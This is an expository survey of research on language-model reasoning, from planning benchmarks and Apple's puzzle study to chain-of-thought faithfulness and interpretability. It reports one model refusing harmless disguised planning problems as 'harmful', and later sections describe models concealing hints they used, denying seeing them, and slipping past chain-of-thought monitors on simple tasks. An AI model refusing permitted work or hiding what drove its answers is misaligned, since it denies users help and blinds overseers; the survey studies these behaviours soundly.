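o1 did better on rare versions of common tasks. It scored 99.9 per cent at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, against 100 per cent for the usual kind. Scores this high can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues also gave o1 a harder sorting task, using lists in which every word began with *i*. It sorted these into alphabetical order substantially more accurately than into reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter acronyms than on ordinary ones, which suggests that longer reasoning made up for less exposure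 to the task in training.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks. One of their eleven tasks was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100 instead of the usual 89. In the right column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. In the left column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. Other tasks used a version of the Python programming language that counts from 1 instead of 0, a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped, and drawings that had to be upside down or rotated.

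A model might fail such a task only because it has misunderstood the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues asked easy questions that depended on the rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 beat guessing on most of the altered tasks, so they had some general skill, but they did consistently and substantially worse than under the usual rules. This was true of GPT-4 even when it was prompted to think step by step. People used to base 10 would also make mistakes in base 9 if they had to hurry, but they could get most sums right with time to write out the carrying, and GPT-4 had room to write out its steps.

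Both sets of tests measure success on unfamiliar problems, one of the four marks of deliberation. The performance gap between common and rare tasks was much smaller for o1 than for earlier models, but o1 still did better when the correct answer was a likely one. The newest tests of this kind use planning problems, in which researchers can change every name without changing the underlying task.

### Blocksworld, plain and in disguise

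Valmeekam (2022) introduced *PlanBench*, a collection of planning tests, because most claims about planning by language models relied on everyday tasks. On such tasks, a model may just remember what people usually do. The best-known test in *PlanBench* is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks between stacks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can take a block only if nothing is on top of it. Its four actions are picking a block up from the table, putting it down on the table, stacking it on another block, and unstacking it.

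One small problem has four blocks. The blue block is on the orange one, and the red and yellow blocks are on the table by themselves. The goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, calls the blocks *a* to *d* and replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words.

| Step | Ordinary version | Disguised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast *b* from *c* |
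| 2 | Put down blue | Succumb *b* |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Attack *c* |
| 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome *c* from *b* |

The prompt for the disguised version gives every rule in full. For example, to "attack" an object, the object must be a "province" (nothing is on the block) and a "planet" (it is on the table), and there must be "harmony" (the hand is empty). The plan can't begin with "attack *c*", because *c* is not a province while *b* is on it.

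The names should not affect a planner, because it uses only the conditions each action requires and the changes the action makes. Replacing the names leaves those conditions and changes intact, so every valid plan in one version has an exact counterpart in the other. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, by Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), compares language models with Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that solved all 600 problems in both versions, averaging about a quarter of a second per problem.

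| Blocksworld problems | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ordinary problems with three to five blocks | 35% | 97.8% |
| The same problems with misleading words | 0.2% | 52.8% |
| The same problems with random strings of characters | Not listed | 37.3% |
| 110 ordinary problems with six to 20 blocks | Not listed | 23.6% |

GPT-4 solved one of the 600 disguised problems. Valmeekam and colleagues then put a dictionary in the prompt, explaining for instance that "*a* craves *b*" means that block A is on block B. A model that could translate a problem, solve it and translate the plan back should have scored about 35 per cent, but GPT-4 scored 10. This is good evidence that it relied on the familiar wording. (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro would not attempt the disguised problems, saying that to answer them would be harmful.)

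o1-preview was a big improvement but still fragile. Its score fell by nearly half when the words changed, and it did badly on problems whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps. When the researchers added an impossible condition to 100 of the goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54. It once defended a plan that left A on B and B on C by arguing that A was "on top of" C. A hundred problems cost $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while Fast Downward cost almost nothing to run on a personal computer.

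Newer models have surpassed most of these results. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of problem from an international planning competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models had no outside tools, and a program checked every plan. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

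| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model that the researchers added to their comparison, solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were meaningless. It sometimes recognised a problem anyway, writing in its reasoning that the puzzle must be Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a grid. But it recognised only four of the eight kinds of problem. Its score fell from 104 to 97 on those four and from 141 to 134 on the four it never recognised. If it had depended on remembering the puzzles, its score should have fallen more on the ones it didn't recognise.

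Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any valid one, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners are still decisively better at it. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their own company, Google DeepMind. They report that it found the shortest possible plans for Blocksworld problems with more than 100 blocks to collect and stack, while a conventional planner limited to 60 seconds failed at about 25. When they recast the problem as an abstract network with no mention of blocks, the model still found shortest plans but began to fail earlier.

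The model solved about 58 per cent of the problems in the series but found the shortest plan for only 21 per cent, which appears to contradict Bohnet and colleagues' statement that its successful plans were always the shortest possible. When each tower contained two blocks to collect instead of one, it found the shortest plan for only 10 per cent, and its other valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent too long. Bohnet and colleagues infer that the model had learned an efficient method for the simple arrangement and used a cruder one when that method did not apply.

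Disguised planning problems remove the help that familiar names give, so they test whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems and whether it puts more effort into harder ones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised Blocksworld problem, far more than for an ordinary one. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for longer when the names were random. The best models now find a valid plan about as often as a specialised program does, though they use much more computing.

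The gap has not closed for every recent model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested two newer models on PlanBench's disguised Blocksworld without extra tools. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent of the problems and GPT-5.4 only 33 per cent. Another language model marked the plans against reference answers. Its verdicts on the same GPT-5.4 plans varied by 6 percentage points, too little to explain the difference between the two models.

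### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known case against reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time without changing the rules, and chose four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
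- In Checker Jumping, rows of red and blue pieces change places by sliding forwards or jumping over each other.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the stacking puzzle that PlanBench uses.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models on puzzles of increasing size. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek R1 against the similar V3, which does not reason at length before answering. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, all the models scored zero or close to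 it.

The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer as they neared the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. The drop was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude. Even when given the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, the models failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues took this to mean that the models had trouble carrying out exact steps, not just discovering them.

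Critics replied that the models had simply run out of room to write. This is easy to check for the Tower of Hanoi. To move *n* disks, a player first moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest disk, then moves the others back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle roughly doubles the number of moves needed. Lawsen (2025) estimated in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that an answer takes about ten tokens per move.

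| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Fits within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, with 23,050 left for reasoning |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

No model with this limit could have written out the solution for 15 disks, so a score of zero there doesn't show whether the models can reason. But they began to collapse at seven or eight disks, where the answer fills at most about 4 per cent of the available space. Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He argues that the models chose to stop, and cites one that gave its reason as "to avoid making this too long".

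Some answers did end that way, but that can't explain most of the failures. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and reported where the first illegal or wrong move came. It typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. A model that stops early to save space leaves a correct but unfinished list, whereas these lists contained mistakes. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested models on puzzles with up to eight disks and found that the length limit never cut off an answer.

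A better reply applies LeCun's arithmetic to moves instead of tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) point out in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that a model which gets each move right 99.99 per cent of the time has only a 44 per cent chance of completing 13 disks. A constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse in reasoning. For example, a model that makes a mistake on 0.27 per cent of its moves would solve five disks 92 per cent of the time, eight disks 50 per cent and ten disks 6 per cent.

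This accounts for the shape of the curve but not every detail. If Claude had made a mistake about once in 100 moves on every puzzle, as its early errors with ten disks suggest, it would have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73 per cent of the time, but it was nearly perfect at that size. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. So its error rate seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle, even though the rule for choosing each move stayed the same. R1 collapsed slightly earlier with randomness in picking tokens turned off, so that randomness was not the cause.

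The critics were right that some River Crossing puzzles in the original study had no solution. These had six or more pairs and a boat for three. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, a puzzle with a boat for *k* people can be solved only if *k* is at least 4 or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs, so a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger cases, and replied that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

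Claude could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. This result is the hardest for the critics to explain away, because the length of the solutions doesn't account for it. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web. If so, success depended partly on how familiar a puzzle was, as in McCoy and colleagues' tests.

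The other main objection was that the models had to answer in text and couldn't run a program. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always produced a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that they knew the method, but it is weak evidence that they could work one out, because the program is a standard textbook example. Shojaee and colleagues compare the objection to that of a student who wants to use software in a test of integration by hand.

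Khan and colleagues let GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini run Python, then asked them to solve a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. The puzzle is too large for a program to solve by trying every possibility. GPT-4o ran a plausible method and gave an invalid answer. o4-mini also started with a faulty method, but it simulated the resulting plan, found that the plan failed and switched to a method that worked. Without Python, o4-mini had sometimes declared smaller, solvable versions "logically impossible". This is only one comparison, but recalling a textbook answer can't explain o4-mini's change of method, and a careful person would also check a plan by simulating it.

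The puzzles test whether models put in more effort as problems get harder, and whether they detect and repair their errors. In early 2025, reasoning models increased their effort only up to a point, and beyond that point they rarely corrected themselves. Some later results are better. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini solved 73 per cent of a series of Tower of Hanoi problems without tools. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator-scheduling task, which is longer than the solution to a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, although such plans can be repetitive. However, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers nine puzzles and includes GPT-5 Pro, still reports a sharp collapse once a solution gets too long for a model to keep track of.

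### Finding mistakes without help

In 2023, several researchers reported that language models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that in some of these experiments, a program stopped the model as soon as its answer was right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* describes their tests without that help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again in light of the review. It did this twice and had to determine for itself whether to change its answer.

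| GPT-4's score | GSM8K, school mathematics | CommonSenseQA, everyday knowledge | HotpotQA, linked facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| After one review | 91.5% | 79.5% | 49.0% |
| After two reviews | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |
| With reviews that stopped once the answer was right | 97.5% | 85.5% | 59.0% |

The score in the last row could only rise, because the procedure let GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers. GPT-4 initially got nine of the 200 mathematics questions wrong, and it corrected four of them under this procedure. When it could revise its correct answers too, the number of wrong answers rose to 22. GPT-4 could often produce a better answer when its wrong answers were identified for it, but it could not reliably identify them itself.

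The other models did the same or worse. GPT-3.5's score on everyday knowledge fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent after one review, apparently because the request to look for problems biased the model towards the other multiple-choice options. Huang and colleagues also had three copies of a model criticise each other's answers. After two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, the copies scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2 per cent.

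*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) attributes failures of self-correction to the prompts, and reports that models do correct themselves when the request is neutral and the randomness is set to zero. But Huang and colleagues had run a very similar test on GPT-4 Turbo, in which they set the randomness to zero and told the model that its answer might be correct or incorrect. Its score on GSM8K still fell from 91.5 to 88.0 per cent after one review, then rose to 90.0 after a second. The 2024 study reports no error bars, so its smaller gains may be due to chance.

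Reviewing a finished answer is also different from catching an error partway through. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in a model's chain of thought and let it continue. Models often recovered, including some with no special training in reasoning. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. R1-Zero's restarts and o4-mini's change of method may be examples of this.

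These experiments all test how well models detect and repair errors, and the gap has narrowed since GPT-4. It persists in long solutions, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet often settled on an early wrong answer and used the rest of its reasoning on it. Researchers were still looking for remedies in 2026. One method in *LEAD* (2026) shows the model only the current position of the puzzle and asks for one move at a time, so it never reads its earlier attempts. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains models to correct themselves on Blocksworld problems. Nobody seems to have repeated Huang and colleagues' exact procedure on the latest reasoning models, so their result may not apply to them.

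### When more reasoning lowered the score

A model can also do worse when it reasons for longer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three sets of questions about people's beliefs and feelings. The hardest set, HiToM, has questions about what one person thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on, in stories where some characters lie. When the researchers raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its score on these questions fell from 83.8 to 69.3 per cent. The change made little difference on the two easier sets.

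| Score | HiToM | ToMATO, conversations | ToMBench, a broad mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| o3 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 69.4% | 78.2% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.9% | 74.9% | 80.1% |

The reasoning models, o3 and R1, did better than their counterparts, GPT-4o and V3, on the broad mixture and slightly worse on the conversations. On the hardest questions, o3 did much better than GPT-4o, but R1 did much worse than V3. Gong and colleagues conclude that skills learned from mathematics and programming don't fully carry over to social reasoning. They also found that R1 and a smaller reasoning model did markedly better without multiple-choice options, because the models had been testing which option fitted best instead of working out the answer.

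Some of the apparent harm from longer reasoning may come from limits on output length. Wherever they could, the researchers limited a model's output to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,200 characters of English. R1's wrong answers on the hardest set clustered between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would cut them off. As one remedy, the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, which raised its score from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent. Further reasoning may have been harmful, or the model may simply have been able to finish its answer once its reasoning was cut short.

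The result for o3 is harder to dismiss if the limit didn't affect it, since only the reasoning effort changed. But low effort still means some reasoning, so the result doesn't show that deliberation was useless. Adding a prompt to think step by step also raised the scores of V3 and another model, neither of which otherwise reasoned at length. When the researchers compared a larger Qwen model with its reasoning on and off, each version solved dozens of the hardest questions that the other missed.

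The belief stories test whether models reason at greater length when questions are harder. They did, but the longer reasoning often failed to produce a right answer, and this problem has persisted, at least for the models tested. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning made models more robust on their altered belief stories, so the effect of reasoning depends on the questions as well as the model.

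## Whether the written steps are the reasoning

Reading a chain of thought as a record of the model's thinking means accepting three separate claims: that writing steps improves the answer, that the content of the steps causes the improvement, and that the steps describe how the model reached its answer. Plenty of evidence supports the first claim. For example, GPT-3 did much better on word problems when Kojima and colleagues told it to think step by step. But writing any text gives the model extra forward passes, so steps could help even if their content did not matter. Their content could also matter without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

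Faithfulness is the degree to which a written chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an ideal case in which the question shapes the steps and the steps determine the answer. But a model can also go straight from the question to the answer and write steps that fit, like a student who looks up the answer at the back of the book and then fills in the working. The steps and the answer will agree either way, so a better test than checking for agreement is to change the steps and see whether the answer changes. Even steps that pass this test may leave out something in the question that influenced the answer.

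### Dots in place of steps

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether writing more before answering helps a model even when the added text is meaningless. They trained a small transformer to write rows of dots before saying whether a list contained three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of 12 numbers, the transformer got 66 per cent right when it answered immediately, which was close to guessing, and 100 per cent when it wrote dots first.

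The network runs all its layers at each dot, even though the dot itself tells the reader nothing. A list of 12 numbers contains 66 pairs. At each dot, one layer can add up a pair and the next can look for a third number that completes it. The final position can then check whether there was a match at any dot. To confirm that the computation at the dots contributed to the answer, the researchers froze the rest of the network and retrained its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots.

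Dots can't replace every kind of written step, because a dot is the same whatever the network has worked out, so it carries no result forward. Dots let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't let it carry out a longer series of steps that depend on each other, as tracking the shuffled cups requires.

The network also had difficulty learning to use the dots. It succeeded when half of its training examples had the pair sums written out, but its accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent when it was trained on dots alone. Training on solutions in which each step depended on the last usually didn't teach it to use dots. Most ordinary worked solutions are of that kind, and Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common questions.

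According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the largest recent models can now do several steps of reasoning while they produce dots or count "1 2 3 4 5". The researchers recovered the intermediate values of this reasoning from the models' hidden states, the vectors inside the network, at the filler positions. This suggests that the models' higher scores don't come only from the different wording of the prompt. A model can therefore improve its answer by writing text whose content contributes nothing.

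### Steps from the wrong maze

A trace can look like reasoning and still have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested such traces in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some networks learned to write only the path. Others first wrote a log of the search that A\*, a standard program, would carry out, listing each square it considered and that square's distance from the start. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the logs, so each maze came with the correct path and a log from some other maze.

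| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct logs | Shuffled logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | The same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops, plus reinforcement learning | The same kind | Not listed | 89.6% | 99.5% |
| With randomly placed walls | The same kind | Not listed | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| With randomly placed walls | Cave-like | Not listed | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Networks trained on shuffled logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given, yet they found more paths. When the researchers shuffled only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the shuffled proportion approached 100 per cent. They concluded that consistency in the intermediate text mattered more than its meaning.

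Even networks trained on correct logs could reach the right path after an invalid search. On the mazes with random walls, 81 per cent of the correct paths came after a valid log. After reinforcement learning, the network solved 89 per cent of these mazes, up from 56, but only 43 per cent of its correct paths came after a valid log. Like this reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's training did not directly reward sound steps.

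The same group's *Position* (2025) objects to calling such text "thoughts" on the grounds that the word encourages people to assume that readable steps cause correct answers and that longer text means more effort. In the maze experiment, log length tracked maze difficulty fairly well on the kind of maze the network had trained on, but not at all on an unfamiliar kind. This weakens the evidence from models that write more on harder problems, since the extra length can be learned from similar examples.

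These results show that a trace can improve answers without describing a solution, but they don't show that R1's traces work this way. R1 learned from human writing, and nobody deliberately paired its problems with irrelevant solutions. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter language model on the mazes, but they also trained it to write irrelevant logs. When He and colleagues erased the written work of ordinary reasoning models, accuracy collapsed, so those models depended on what they wrote. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions an intermediate view, that a chain of thought is best considered an "externalized computational state". On this view, it is more like the figures someone jots down during a long sum than an explanation of the sum.

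### Planted mistakes

A more direct test of whether a model uses its written steps is to put a mistake in one. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had solved correctly. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model then reached a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy falls in the same order, from 86.5 to 74.8 to 57.9 per cent, so the steps seemed to constrain its answers more on the tests that were harder for it.

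When the model ignored a planted mistake, it may have bypassed its written reasoning, as Jia and Mu suppose, or it may have reread the question and corrected the number without saying so. The type of mistake also seems to have mattered, although Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation to difficulty. On one set of long arithmetic problems, a changed number led to a wrong answer 64.5 per cent of the time, but a false statement in words did so only about a fifth of the time.

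A similar contrast between easy and hard questions appears inside much larger models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's hidden states, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before the text revealed it. The answer was in effect fixed while the text still read as if it were undecided. Stopping the models once the probe was confident saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on these questions, with similar accuracy, but only up to 30 per cent on difficult science questions.

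The study also found that "wait" and "aha" moments occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction changed a great deal. R1-Zero's sudden increase in its use of "wait" may therefore have been more than a verbal habit, although the word alone can't show that a particular restart was useful.

### Slipping the model an answer

None of these experiments tests whether a chain of thought reveals everything that influenced the answer. For that, researchers usually slip the model an answer and check whether it admits to having used it:

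1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, they read the new chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They influenced models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard with suggested answers or patterns in the example questions, such as the position of the correct option. The models' explanations never mentioned these influences. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that this refutes the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the written steps.

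In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether reasoning models mention the hints that change their answers. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that some reasoning models even wrote that they had not seen a hint they had used.

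Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In about 10,000 cases a model switched to the suggested option. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also depended on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
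|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7% |
| This option comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints in this study, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the version of R1 and the method of marking may also have differed. Marking alone can change the result a lot. Two marking methods, applied to the same answers from Qwen3.5-27B, gave rates of 68.3 and 98.9 per cent for mentioning the hint. A single percentage is therefore weak evidence of how faithful a model is in general.

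Users may also see less than the researchers did. By a rough keyword count, the 12 models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" sometimes answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. In such cases, the model must have written at least one of the arguments to support an answer it was inclined to give anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3 per cent of the question pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0 per cent and R1 5.3 per cent.

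### When the model needs the steps

The hints in these studies were easy to follow. A model can take in "the answer is A" in one forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. This was the basis of an August 2025 reply from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reply, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and predicts that it will be most revealing when the model can't do the task without it.

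METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that the models had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from simple to complex. In one, an email gives the answer as 4 more than the solution to a riddle about someone who bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and has 8 inches left. The pasta was 11 inches long, so the answer is 15.

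When the clues were too complex for a model to use without written steps, METR found only three possible cases of unfaithfulness in 21,272 runs. But its standard was looser than Anthropic's. A chain passed if it either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out, even if it gave a false account of where the numbers came from. In METR's example, a model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, and then does the multiplication. By Anthropic's standard, which requires the model to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a clue.

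Which standard is better depends on the question. A reader who wants to know why a model preferred one answer needs to know about the professor or the dream. The looser standard is more relevant to whether the written steps produced the answer, and the models did very well by that standard. However, METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make them rely on the clues at all, which may have made them more open about doing so. A separate model that read the problem, the chain of thought and the final answer, but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the cases in which the first model had used one.

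The pattern still held for the models of 2026. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, gave 11 models questions that they could usually answer, with hints towards a wrong option. Every model followed some of the simple hints without saying so. GPT-5.5 did this most. It chose the hinted option without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option with no hint. With hints that required a calculation, this difference was no more than 5 points for any model, and models that followed the hints wrote out the calculation. Dhoot acknowledges that the models may simply have been less inclined to follow the harder hints, so the small difference doesn't by itself show that they were more honest.

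### An explanation that did not match

It would be easier to check whether a model's explanation is true if researchers could watch its computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic partly managed this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a second network that imitates the original but replaces its feed-forward steps with 30 million "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word, a rhyme or a number ending in 6. They traced which features contributed to an answer, then tested the result by turning the corresponding activity up or down in the original model.

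Lindsey and colleagues traced how a language model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum had to end in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The tracing showed no sign of that method. The researchers explain that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways, and that its explanations imitate the ones people write.

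People give false explanations too. In Wason and Evans's experiment with the card puzzle, participants confidently justified whichever solution they had been given, much as models do with a planted hint. If an inaccurate account of one's reasoning proved that no reasoning had taken place, it would prove the same about people.

But Claude explained the sum after answering, just as people gave Wason and Evans their reasons afterwards, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and the model can use it. The nearest human equivalent is working on paper, which can be essential to a long multiplication even if the person doing it couldn't explain how they knew that 6 × 7 is 42. Psychologists tested for deliberation by hurrying people or loading their working memory and watching how the answers changed, rather than relying on what people said about their thinking. Erasing or altering a model's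 written steps is the same kind of experiment, and it is better evidence of whether the model relies on those steps than asking it to describe its thinking.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Using the tracing method, Anthropic's researchers also found reasoning that a model had not written down. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Anthropic says they had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought and choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

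They then intervened at that point:

- With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model ended the line with "habit".
- With the rhyme feature suppressed, it ended with "jaguar", according to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*.
- With "green" or "rabbit" inserted in 25 other poems, it ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. After a first line about gray clouds and rain, for instance, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green."

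Turning the same features up or down at other words in the line did not change its ending. The planned word also shaped the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features on the line break made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up a comparison, and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit".

A model that writes one token at a time can plan ahead in this way because a forward pass computes more than the next token. Later passes can use the hidden states from the line break through attention. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives a much smaller example. To answer "An astronomer", a model has to choose "An" over "A" before writing the noun, so looking at least one word ahead makes its next-word predictions more accurate.

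This is strong evidence against the claim that such models can't look ahead, which Newport had treated as a consequence of how they work. It doesn't account for GPT-4's failure with the poem in the "Sparks" paper, where it chose an opening line that could not be reversed. Finding a rhyme requires one suitable word, while that poem required checking whether a whole sentence worked backwards. The researchers also didn't see Claude compose several complete lines and reject the worse ones, so choosing "rabbit" may have been planning without deliberation, in the psychologists' terms.

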